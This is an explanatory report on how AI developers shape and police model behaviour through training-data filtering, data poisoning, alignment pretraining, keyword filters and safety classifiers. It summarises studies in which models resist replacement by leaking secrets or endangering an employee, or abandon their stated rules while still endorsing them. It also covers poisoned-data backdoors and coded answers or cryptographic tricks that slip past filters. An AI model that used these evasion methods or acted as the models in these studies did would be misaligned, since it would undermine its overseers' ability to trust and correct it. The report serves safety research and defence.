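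Developers usually report the share of unwanted documents that a filter catches, but for this kind of attack the number it misses matters more. In a collection of 500 million documents, 250 is one in two million. Ordinary tests of the finished model would probably not reveal the attack either, since the model behaves normally until someone uses the phrase.

The experiment tested a simple behaviour, writing gibberish, in models that were small compared with today's leading ones, so it does not show that 250 documents could produce every behaviour an attacker might want. In a separate test, Souly and colleagues planted a switch from English to German, which slowly weakened as they continued training on clean text. They also planted examples in the much smaller sets that developers use for refusal training, and there too the number of planted examples mattered more than their share of the total.

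### What a model loses along with the bad examples

Removing toxic text from training data can make a model produce less of it, but can also make the model slightly worse at recognising it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre et al., 2023) reports the effects of using a toxicity filter to remove about 9 percent of a large collection. A combined score for how much toxic text the model produced fell by about 18 percent, while its ability to recognise toxic text fell by only about 1 percent.

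The drawback may be greater when a model is trained further. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models with about a billion weights on C4, a heavily filtered web collection, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. They kept the amount of clean text constant and varied the share of forum posts from 0 to 25 percent. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxic text as it writes.

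The table gives toxicity scores on one of their two tests, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is better.

| Correction after pretraining | Clean text only | 10 percent forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
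| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

The model trained on forum posts was more toxic than the model trained only on clean text before any correction, but less toxic after every correction. The difference was small with example conversations and large with steering. With steering, toxicity was lowest when forum posts made up 10 percent of the training data, and it rose again at higher percentages.

Li, Chen and colleagues attribute the result to how a model stores concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so some of their representations overlap. If toxic language is rare in the training data, its representation may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, and trying to suppress it disturbs them too. More examples make the representation more distinct and therefore easier to suppress. As evidence, the researchers found that simple classifiers could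 recognise toxic text more accurately from a model's internal activity when the model had been trained on forum posts.

Ten percent is a large amount, and Li, Chen and colleagues say other developers would need to find their own figure by experiment. The strongest steering also made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. But Maini and colleagues found a similar problem with harmful requests. They scored web pages from 0 (safest) to 5 and trained one model only on pages that scored 0. After the same refusal training and maths problems as before, it complied with 43.8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 38.8 percent for the model trained on everything. They suspect that a model trained without unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it.

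### Adding examples of good conduct

Maini and colleagues had more success when they put the harmful subjects back in a different form. They had a language model rewrite moderately unsafe pages to explain the risks, which reduced compliance with harmful requests to 33.6 percent. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and compliance fell to 25.1 percent. Articles on why such requests are wrong brought compliance down to 20 percent. Also marking unsafe passages with a warning tag during pretraining lowered it to about 8 percent, while adding such tags only in later training left it at about 30 percent.

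*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a model that has to play the part of an AI assistant might imitate the web's many stories about machines that deceive people or resist being switched off. The researchers trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. For one model, they used a word list to remove most of this text. For two others, they added millions of generated articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a difficult choice and acts either well or badly. The added text made up about 1 percent of the training data.

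The researchers then gave the models thousands of invented situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any refusal training. The added documents described situations like those in the first set of questions. The second set came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents to match it.

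| What the model read about AI | Questions matched by added documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| The usual web text | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| The usual text, plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| The usual text, plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it also worked on the textbook questions. Much of the difference remained after later training. After all four models had the same training on conversations and preferred answers, the one with good examples chose badly 9 percent of the time when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 34 percent for the model with the usual web text. The additions lowered the average score across seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

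After the later training, the model first trained on text about AI behaving badly behaved better than the one first trained on the usual web text, which fits the findings on toxic text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad conduct may make it easier to correct later. They also report that the added documents did not protect a model against emergent misalignment.

Answering a multiple-choice question about an invented dilemma is still very different from doing a job. Li, Wichers and colleagues used a harder test, in which a model handles a company's e-mail, discovers that the company may replace it, and can prevent this by leaking secrets or putting an employee in danger. They first trained models on documents that explained the intended principles and the reasons for them, and then on conversations that followed those principles. The share of harmful actions fell from 68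 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another. Neither type of training was nearly as effective alone.

Explaining the reasons for the rules also helped. When the documents only listed rules, one model misused its own safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20 percent of cases. This fell to 2 percent when the documents also gave reasons, but only to 12 percent when they gave more detailed rules of about the same total length instead.

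### Where the improvement fades

Larger models and more realistic tests have given less encouraging results. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models, on 340 million tokens of the documents from Tice and colleagues. They trained one version on documents about AI behaving well and another on documents about AI behaving badly, while a third skipped this stage. They then trained all three to reason through maths and programming problems.

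On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic chat tests, the version trained on documents about bad conduct usually did about as well as the one trained on documents about good conduct, and both did at least as well as the version trained on neither. When the models used tools to carry out tasks, the averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that the documents may help mainly by drawing the model's attention to the subject, whatever the AI in the story does.

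OpenAI left out safety training to measure the effect of the documents alone. That may partly explain why Li, Wichers and colleagues got much better results, since their documents worked well only when combined with examples of good conduct. But in one of their two models, enough examples with written reasoning worked about as well without the documents.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that a small number of later examples can undo the effect of a very large number of documents. The models in the study chose ships for trading voyages and could either maximise profit or follow a charter of rules that sometimes required a more expensive ship. The researchers trained a large open-weight model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the most profitable ship was also the one the charter required. In tests where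 profit and the charter conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

The researchers then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the assistant chose profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. The two versions were hard to tell apart in conversation because both could describe the charter and endorsed it about equally often. A developer that tested the second version only by asking about its principles would have missed the change.

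The model also had trouble following rules it had only read about. In another experiment, the later examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules. The model followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had never read the charter. The documents helped, but the model still broke these two rules too often for them to be much of a safeguard.

Conduct that a model learns in conversation may also fail to carry over when it uses tools. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* reports that nearly all of the good-conduct training for its Claude 4 models used ordinary chat. This had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but it was not enough in tests where the model acted on its own with tools. When Anthropic later tried similar training on a smaller model, the rate of harmful actions fell only slightly.

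### Finding and correcting a mistake

Nobody can read a whole training collection. Tice and colleagues pretrained each of their models on about 500 billion tokens, or very roughly 375 billion words. At 250 words a minute, a thousand people reading full time would need more than 12 years to finish. Developers therefore rely on software to identify what a collection contains. Maini and colleagues trained one of their safety classifiers on 10,000 examples labelled by a language model, so mistakes in those labels could affect decisions about hundreds of billions of tokens. People can check samples, but a sample of 10,000 documents would almost certainly miss all 250 planted ones in a collection of 500 million.

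Removing a subject from the training data also affects everyone who uses the model. Much of the knowledge that worries developers is dual-use, meaning it has both legitimate and harmful uses. A hospital laboratory may need to know how a virus becomes resistant to a drug, but a training-data filter cannot account for who will ask. In July 2026 Anthropic described a possible solution, with the same aim as gradient routing, that keeps dual-use knowledge in separate modules a provider can switch on or off. The developer still has to decide which knowledge belongs in those modules, and the provider has to decide who may use them.

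A mistake in choosing the data stays in the weights until the developer trains the model further or trains a new one. Some mistakes are easier to correct than others. If a filter removed too much, the developer can train the model on the missing documents, much as an attacker would. Missing examples of good conduct are also fairly easy to add. When Tice and colleagues added such examples only in the last 1 percent of pretraining, the model chose badly 15.2 percent of the time after later training, compared with 13.2 percent when they added them throughout.

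Removing something a model has already learned is harder, because behaviour that further training has only suppressed can return, as it did after the maths problems. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted documents is more reliable but expensive. Each full training run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, for models far smaller than those leading companies sell. Retraining is also slow, so a provider that discovers a problem in a model already in use needs another way to limit the damage in the meantime.

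### Facts and dispositions

A provider's claim about training data is easier to believe when it concerns which facts a model knows than when it concerns how the model tends to act. O'Brien and colleagues noticed this difference. Their filters gave lasting protection when the target was specialised scientific knowledge, but other researchers had found that filtering out toxic or generally harmful text sometimes made models easier to manipulate.

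Filtering training data probably works better for laboratory procedures than for dishonesty because a procedure contains many specific details that a model cannot easily reconstruct from other text. A model needs to understand lies to follow a detective novel or warn someone about a scam, and a model that understands lies can also tell them. A filter that removed every example of deception would also remove much of history and fiction.

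Suppose a provider claims that its model knows very little about making a certain poison. That claim is specific enough for outside chemists to test. They can question the model and then try to teach it the subject, much as O'Brien and colleagues did. A low score does not guarantee that the model knows nothing useful.

If the provider claims to have removed a tendency to deceive, testers need to see what the model does in situations unlike its training examples, especially when it uses tools and has something to gain by deceiving. They also need to test the version that customers will use, because later training on a few examples may have changed its behavior. The model's account of its principles is weak evidence, since the two versions in the shipping experiment endorsed the charter about equally often, but one broke it in 87 percent of test cases.

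## Blocking listed words, and the rules that can be enforced exactly

A provider that discovers a problem in a finished model can add a keyword filter the same day, without retraining. Developers also use word lists to clean training data, but a filter on live traffic must run almost instantly, and each mistake affects someone waiting for an answer.

The filter first normalises the text, rewriting it in a standard form so that trivial differences do not matter. Computers store "A" and "a" as different characters, and can store "é" either as one character or as "e" followed by an accent. A Chinese service also has to match traditional characters with their simplified forms. The filter then compares the normalised text with its list. An entry may be a word, a phrase, a pattern such as any 16-digit number, or a combination of words that appear far apart in the message. Checking a message against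 thousands of entries takes very little computing.

If the prompt contains a listed word, the provider can refuse before the model starts writing. If the answer contains one, the provider can stop the output at that point, or replace the text already on the screen with a notice.

Suppose a book club's chatbot must not give away the ending of a detective novel, so the club puts the murderer's name, Clara Finch, on its list of blocked words. A reader who asks how old Clara Finch is in the first chapter gets an error message, which is a false positive. Another reader asks who did it and learns that it was the victim's sister, which is a false negative. The club could add "sister" to the list, but that would also block harmless questions about the victim's family.

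Lists cause extra trouble in Chinese, which has no spaces between words. Zhu, Bronk and Wallach (2011), in *An Analysis of Chinese Search Engine Filtering*, tested Baidu, Google, Yahoo and Bing with Chinese queries. They found that pornographic terms were filtered so aggressively that harmless terms containing the same common characters were sometimes removed too. For some queries, the only results came from a short list of sites that the Chinese government owned or controlled. Allowing only what is on a list prevents surprises much better than blocking listed items, but it also removes almost everything else.

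### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In November 2024, ChatGPT users discovered that the name "David Mayer" ended their conversations. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that this happened wherever the name appeared in a prompt, and that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, had the same effect. If ChatGPT had already begun its answer, it stopped and erased the text, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Cuthbertson's *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (2024) reported that users then had to open a new chat.

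Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed ChatGPT's errors on certain names to a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule in the software around the model. Developers who used OpenAI's models through its API had no trouble with the names, so the models themselves could still write them.

The list probably began with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had generated false statements that he went to prison for bribery, when he had in fact exposed other people's misconduct. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter them out. Ars Technica inferred that the other names were on the list because of similar complaints. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* objected that nobody outside OpenAI knew this. It suggested that Guido Scorza, an Italian data-protection expert, was on the list because he had asked OpenAI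 to delete its data about him.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about some people to protect their privacy. Later it said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed the block.

The filter seems to have been very effective at blocking listed names, since a listed name reliably ended the conversation. It was less accurate as protection against false stories, because it could block harmless requests and miss false claims. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a pupil named David Mayer. The filter would also have missed a false story that referred to Hood only as the mayor of his town.

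### Filters in Chinese chatbots

Chinese providers have a legal reason to filter. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2017 cybersecurity law and 2020 rules on online content that require companies to filter and penalise those that don't. Later rules for generative AI require services to "uphold the core socialist values" and bar them from generating content that may harm national security.

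In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) examined how five chatbots carry out such rules. They worked with three experts on Chinese censorship to write 80 questions on sensitive subjects, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. In March 2025 they asked each service all 240 versions five times. They recorded both the text on the screen and the traffic between the browser and the provider's servers, which helped them distinguish a filter's block from a refusal by the model.

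| Service | Versions blocked at least once, out of 240 | Stage with the most blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) | Answer (79% of its blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) | Answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | Answer (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | Prompt (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | Prompt (89%) |

The percentages show how differently companies can apply the same law, but they do not describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions likely to trigger a block. Three of the services also blocked some questions between the two stages, after searching the web and before showing any answer.

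If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a prompt once, it blocked that prompt all five times it was submitted. Each of these prompts contained a word or combination of words that was enough to trigger the filter. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao blocked the same prompts in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English, which suggests that they keep separate lists for Chinese and English.

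Blocks on answers were much less consistent. Across the five services, Ablove and colleagues counted 349 questions with blocked answers, but only 29 of these had their answers blocked all five times. A prompt is the same text each time, but a model generates its words partly at random, so a sensitive term may appear in one answer and not in the next. Even if a filter applies its list without error, users may get an answer about a subject one day and a refusal the next.

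Some of the blocked answers were harmless. When the researchers asked Qwen "Who is the leader of China?", the model correctly named Xi Jinping and described his offices. The service then replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content.

Late blocking also leaks text. DeepSeek and Qwen had usually sent almost the whole answer to the user's computer before withdrawing it. Baidu-Chat sent complete answers and displayed only part of them. A provider can avoid this by holding the answer on its servers until the filter has finished. OpenAI does this for users it has reason to suspect, but those users wait longer.

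Counting only blocked replies can greatly underestimate how much a service suppresses. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an audit of DeepSeek's R1 model through the company's API. Only 12 of 646 politically sensitive topics produced an error or an empty reply. Far more often the model answered but left something out, and its reasoning sometimes differed noticeably from its final answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* calls a refusal "hard" censorship and an evasive answer "soft" censorship. It also reports that R1's evasions carry over to other models trained to imitate it. A filter outside R1 would not explain that, so at least some of the behaviour probably comes from training.

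### When a perfect filter exists

The book club and the providers wanted to control the meaning of answers, but their lists could only check which characters the answers contained. A more capable filter would make fewer mistakes. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) worked out when a filter could avoid mistakes entirely.

Let Σ be a finite alphabet and Σ* the set of all finite strings of its characters. A policy is a set B of forbidden strings, and every string outside B is permitted. A filter F takes a prompt u and an output w and always returns F(u, w) = 1 (block) or F(u, w) = 0 (pass). The filter is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. Either condition is easy to meet alone. For example, a filter that blocks everything blocks every forbidden output.

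A set B of strings is decidable if some algorithm, however slow, can take any string, stop after a finite time and correctly answer whether the string belongs to B. For example, the set of strings that contain the letter "q" is decidable, because a program can read each string to the end and check.

The theorem applies to a model that can produce every string in Σ*, given the right prompt and random choices. For such a model, an exact filter exists if and only if B is decidable.

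One direction of the proof is immediate. If an algorithm decides B, the provider can use it as the filter.

For the other direction, assume that an exact filter F exists, and take any string w. F takes both a prompt and an output, so we first need a prompt that can produce w. List all combinations of prompts and random choices in a fixed order and run the model on each until it produces w. This search ends because the model can produce every string. Call the resulting prompt π(w), and compute F(π(w), w). Because F is exact, the result is 1 if w is in B and 0 if it is not. These steps work for every string, so they are an algorithm that decides B.

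Any filter for an undecidable policy also makes infinitely many mistakes. If a filter were wrong about only finitely many strings, someone could list those strings and reverse the filter's decision on each. The corrected filter would decide B, which is impossible. So a filter that never passes a forbidden output must block infinitely many permitted ones. Language models used as filters have the same limit, however large they are.

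### Phrases and programs

A provider can exactly enforce a rule such as "never print this phrase". A program scans the output once for the phrase, in a number of steps equal to the output's length. It can also enforce some rules about context, such as allowing one word only when a certain other word immediately follows it.

The rule "never print a program that does harm" is harder to enforce exactly. For example, a program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and delete all the user's files if it finds one. Classifying this program correctly would require settling Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742.

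A filter might handle that program correctly, but no filter can do so for every program of this kind. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. A modern version of the argument supposes that such an algorithm exists. Someone could then write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping if the prediction is that it will run forever. The prediction is wrong in both cases, so no such algorithm can exist.

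For any computation M, there is a program that runs M and then deletes the user's files. If M itself is harmless, this program does harm exactly when M stops. A perfect filter for harmful programs would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which no program can do, so such a filter cannot exist. This conclusion holds as long as the model can write every program of this form, even if it cannot produce every string.

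Amer and colleagues found that similar-looking rules can fall on opposite sides of the line:

| Rule for the model | Can a filter be exact? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Never print a listed phrase | Yes | A program can search for the phrase |
| Never print a false sentence of arithmetic | No | By a theorem of Kurt Gödel, no algorithm can list all the true ones |
| Never print a false sentence of arithmetic that uses only addition | Yes | An algorithm for these sentences exists |
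| Never print a program that would delete files | No | It would solve Turing's problem |
| Never print a program that would delete files within its first million steps | Yes | The filter can simulate a million steps and look |

Many real rules do not fit in the table because nobody has defined which strings they forbid. For example, "Do not give away the ending" becomes a policy in the mathematical sense only once someone has specified which answers give it away. Amer and colleagues also considered messages that lead a reader to do harm, but they proved their result only for a hypothetical reader who has unlimited time and carries out every encoded program perfectly. They note that the theorem is not about persuading people.

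### Answers that only the user can read

Real models have length limits, so they cannot produce every string. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) looked for a limit on what filters can do that would hold even for short answers. They distinguished syntactic rules, which concern a text's form (such as a ban on listed slurs), from semantic rules, which concern its meaning (such as a ban on explaining how to commit a crime).

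The argument assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any code the user describes, and that the user may know how to reverse a code the filter does not know. It also requires a semantic rule to treat a text and its coded version alike if the recipient can decode it. That is reasonable, because a translated secret is still revealed to anyone who can read the translation.

They proved from this that the filter must permit everything or nothing. Suppose it permits some answers and forbids others. For any permitted answer, some code turns a forbidden answer into exactly that text. The filter checks only the text, so it cannot rule out that the user knows the code. The rule about coded versions then requires the filter to forbid the answer, which contradicts the assumption that it was permitted.

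The proof uses a very strict standard of certainty, under which the user might know any possible code, including codes nobody has thought of. Glukhov and colleagues concede that real models make mistakes when following complicated instructions, although tools that run code could remove much of this difficulty, and that an attacker usually doesn't know in advance which answers a filter permits. A filter that accepts a small chance of error can reasonably let through an ordinary bread recipe, even though it could be a coded message.

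This result is consistent with Amer and colleagues' theorem that an exact filter always exists for answers of limited length. Their theorem assumes that the set of forbidden strings is fixed in advance, whereas in this result, whether a string is forbidden depends on what its recipient can decode.

As one remedy, Glukhov and colleagues discuss letting the model choose only from answers people have approved in advance. A bank could do this for questions about opening hours, but it would lose most of the benefit of a language model. More generally, they recommend treating misuse as a computer security problem. Security engineers do not expect any single check to be perfect, so they rely on controlling access and monitoring users.

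### Filters that are weaker than the model

A decidable rule can still be too slow to check. Providers generally want a filter that uses much less compute than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies what such a filter can miss.

The main theorem concerns a filter that examines prompts. Its makers may experiment on the model beforehand, but in use the filter must run significantly faster than the model and without full access to the model's weights. The theorem also requires that innocent prompts be varied and that time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but that take a set amount of computing to solve, with no shortcut. Cryptographers have proposed several and widely believe that they work, but nobody has proved it.

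Under these assumptions, for any source of varied innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of prompts that make it produce harmful output, and the filter cannot distinguish these prompts from the innocent ones. This is because only the model has enough time to solve the puzzle.

A second theorem covers filters that examine answers, including filters that run for longer than the model, as long as they cannot break the cryptography. For every model, there is a similar model and a definition of harm for which no such filter can distinguish the similar model's harmful answers from the original model's answers.

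Both theorems prove that such models exist, but not that any model on sale is one of them. Ball and colleagues built their model for the proof and admit that its behaviour may be contrived, but they argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that experts had considered a theoretical curiosity.

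The paper concludes that a developer cannot make a model safe with outside filters alone, and that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement. The first claim follows from the theorems if "safe" means safe for every possible model. It applies less strongly to a provider that runs its own model, because that provider holds the weights and can build a filter that examines the model's internal activity. The second claim goes further than the proof, which shows that outside judgement can fail but not that a model's own judgement would succeed. Jailbreaks are good evidence that the model's own judgement often fails too.

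### Accurate filters despite the theorems

We can't tell from any of these results how often a filter will be wrong in practice. Antivirus software is worth running even though Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a computer virus.

Amer and colleagues make the point precisely. In ordinary use, a model gives each possible answer with some probability. However many answers are possible, some finite set of them accounts for more than 99.9 percent of the total probability. If someone correctly sorts that set into permitted and forbidden answers, a filter can pass the permitted ones and block every other string. This filter never passes a forbidden answer, and it blocks a permitted one less than 0.1 percent of the time. The same reasoning works for any percentage below 100 and any policy, including undecidable ones.

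The argument shows that undecidability alone cannot force a filter's average error above any particular level. It gives no practical way to build the filter, because a chatbot's collection would be far too large for people to sort, and no single algorithm could sort every such collection for an undecidable policy.

A length limit makes an exact filter possible in principle. If a model chooses from 100,000 tokens and stops after 1,000 of them, it has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of full length. That number is finite, so a complete table of correct verdicts exists mathematically, although no computer could store it. A much shorter program might give the same verdicts. The theorem doesn't establish whether such a program exists, and Amer and colleagues warn against concluding that exact filters for limited answers must require large computing resources.

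Rules about actions are often easier to enforce exactly than rules about text. A monitor is a program that watches another program while it runs and can stop it before its next action. To enforce a ban on deleting files, the monitor stops the program when it tries to delete one. This prevents every deletion and never interrupts a program that deletes nothing. A filter that reads the program beforehand can't be this exact, because no filter can tell for every program whether it will ever delete a file.

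The monitor can enforce a rule exactly only if someone has listed the forbidden actions and the monitor can observe and stop every action. The rule proposed by Siddiqui and colleagues, which keeps a model away from a bank account, meets these conditions. The approach does not help when the harm lies in what a text says. If an assistant may send e-mails but not misleading ones, the "send" command is the same for both, so the monitor has to evaluate the message itself. A chatbot without tools only delivers text, so almost every rule for it has this problem.

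### Replacing "never" with a rate

Amer and colleagues recommend writing any ban on model text with a certain meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate. The rule should state which errors it allows, how often, under what use and against which adversary, and who reviews the cases that go wrong.

Adversarial use needs a separate figure because an average can hide the damage one determined person does. Let α be the share of uses that come from an adversary, σ the chance that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the filter, and λ the smallest loss from such an output. The expected loss per use is then at least α × σ × λ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one use in 100,000 comes from an adversary, who succeeds one time in five and causes at least $1 million of damage. Only two uses in a million end in a successful attack, so the filter's average record looks excellent, but the expected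 loss is still at least $2 per use, averaged over all uses, including harmless ones.

There also needs to be a figure for how often permitted text is blocked, because otherwise a provider could meet its target by refusing nearly everything. Amer and colleagues also raise the possibility, which they did not observe, that too much blocking can itself be dangerous. For example, a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar method that someone needs to find a flaw.

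A provider could replace the ban "the chatbot must never write malicious software" with a rule like the following. The numbers are again invented. A program counts as malicious if three of five independent reviewers judge it malicious under a published definition. In a random sample of ordinary programming requests from the past three months, at most 1 answer in 10,000 contains such a program, and the filter blocks at most 1 legitimate answer in 500. Ten experienced testers with normal paid accounts and 40 hours each succeed in no more than 2 of 100 assigned tasks. A named team with the authority to change the filter examines every known failure and every complaint about a wrongly blocked answer.

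Outsiders can check this version, though it sounds weaker than "never". To support the figure of 1 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, reviewers would need to find no malicious programs in about 30,000 randomly chosen answers. That result would apply only to requests like those in the sample, and the testers' result would apply only to attackers with skill, time and access similar to theirs. If customers start using the chatbot for different work, or a new method of attack spreads, the provider has to measure again.

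The provider can still rule out some actions entirely. If the chatbot runs the programs it writes, a monitor can block every command that deletes a file outside a test folder, whatever the program was meant to do.

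## Screening requests and answers with classifiers

Unlike a word list, a classifier can often distinguish a pupil's question about why chlorine gas is poisonous from a request by someone who wants to use it as a weapon. Developers train it on many examples of each kind of request, but nobody can look up the rule it follows, so they have to test it to find out how often it is wrong.

Anthropic has described in detail how it built and tested classifiers meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that takes far less compute to run.

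### From written rules to labelled examples

Anthropic starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what to block and what to allow. In the example that Sharma and colleagues published, the rules block help with obtaining, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemical weapons, and with getting around export checks. The list of permitted subjects is much longer. It includes the chemistry of baking, batteries and fireworks, as well as school laboratory procedures, so that the classifier does not learn to flag all chemistry. It also includes other kinds of wrongdoing. A request for help with a Ponzi scheme counts as harmless here, presumably because other safeguards deal with fraud.

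A language model without the usual refusals then writes requests that fall under each rule, together with harmful and harmless answers. Because the model writes each text to fit a particular rule, the developer knows the label without paying anyone to read it. Even this model sometimes refuses, so another model removes the refusals. Otherwise the classifier might learn to treat a polite refusal as a harmful answer.

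Developers then multiply the examples by translating and rephrasing them and adding known jailbreaks. They also use a language model to invent new attacks. Sharma and colleagues found that poor examples can make a classifier worse, so they recommend checking that each invented attack gets a harmful answer from an unguarded model.

Generated requests also tend to be tidier than the ones people type. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's report on an open-weight classifier built in a similar way, describes two remedies. The company had its generating model imitate the tone and length of real messages, and it paired each kind of harmful request with a legitimate one on the same subject. For example, a would-be arsonist and a fire investigator may both ask about accelerants. If the word appears equally often in harmful and legitimate examples, the classifier has to learn the difference in purpose.

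### Training and the silent trial

The developer then trains a small language model on the labelled examples, which takes much less computing than training the main model. Astroware AI trained the smaller of its two classifiers, with 800 million weights, in eight hours on two high-end chips. To block something new, the developer can add a rule, generate examples and train again.

The developer then chooses a threshold, often by limiting the share of ordinary conversations the classifier may block. Cunningham and colleagues measured this share on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and usually set the limit at 0.1 percent.

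Before letting the classifier block anything, the provider can have it score every exchange in real traffic and record what it would have blocked, without affecting users. Engineers call this a shadow deployment. Anthropic did this with its newest system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system flagged 0.05 percent of queries, which would mean 500 interruptions a day for a service with a million daily queries.

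A silent trial is a good way to find false positives, because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless and people can inspect the few exchanges the classifier flags. It reveals little about false negatives, because nobody knows which of the other 99.95 percent of exchanges were harmful. To measure false negatives, a provider has to arrange attacks whose purpose it knows.

The software that acts on the score needs testing too. Sharma and colleagues found that in Anthropic's first large test, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens, roughly 100 words, reach the user each time the classifier correctly flagged a harmful answer. The error made it seem that one participant had defeated the classifier completely.

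### Request, answer or both

A provider that screens only requests can block a harmful one before the main model generates any text, but the classifier has to predict from the request alone what the answer will contain. A vague request may lead to a dangerous answer, while an alarming one may lead to a harmless answer or a refusal.

A classifier that screens answers works with the text the model wrote, but an answer can be ambiguous without its question. "Yes, use twice that amount and leave it overnight" could be advice on soaking beans or on making something harmful.

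Anthropic's first version used one classifier for requests and another for answers, and each caught attacks that the other missed. In a sample of prompts from people Anthropic had paid to attack the system, about 14 percent succeeded against a model with only refusal training. Adding the request classifier reduced this to 2 percent, and using both classifiers reduced it to 0.5 percent.

Further testing showed that some harmful exchanges got past both classifiers because neither considered the request and the answer together. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the request first, then repeatedly scores the answer in the context of the request as the answer is generated. Their existing request classifier did this well, so they needed no new training method. However, a larger model now had to process the answers, which increased the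 computation needed for screening by 50 percent.

Other developers screen only requests. HaloGuard's makers do this, and they warn that a harmless request can become unsafe once the main model combines it with a retrieved document or earlier messages. Google DeepMind also looked only at requests when it studied classifiers that detect attempts to use its Gemini models for cyberattacks (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

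### Stopping an answer part-way

If a provider streams an answer, the classifier has to score it again after every token or every few tokens.

Training a classifier to do this is awkward because the examples have only one label for the whole text. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict that final label from every partial version of the answer. Let y be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and let p_t be the classifier's estimate after t tokens. For an answer of T tokens, training mainly reduces the sum

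BCE(y, p₁) + BCE(y, p₂) + … + BCE(y, p_T)

where BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as an estimate moves away from the correct label.

In use, one high score ends the answer and a later low score cannot restart it, so only the highest score so far matters. Training on this running maximum from the beginning was unstable, because only the highest-scoring token affects the weights. Sharma and colleagues therefore first trained on each token's score and gradually moved to the maximum.

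Even when a classifier correctly blocks an answer, the user may already have read something harmful. To measure how often this happens, researchers took 10,000 answers that a model had written in response to jailbreaks. The classifiers blocked 96.7 percent of them. For each answer blocked by the answer classifier, the researchers used a language model to check whether the part a user would have seen before the block was harmful. It was in 117 cases, or 1.17 percent of the 10,000 answers.

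The classifiers had missed 330 answers altogether, so late blocking increased the number of failures by about a third. The true effect depends on how complete an answer must be for the judging model to count it as a failure, since half a set of instructions may be useless to a beginner but enough for a chemist. Lowering the classifiers' blocking threshold would stop answers sooner but also interrupt more harmless ones.

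### The version of 2025

Sharma and colleagues tested two systems whose results are easily confused. For the larger test they used a prototype that would have refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, but the prototype let them find out how much protection was possible.

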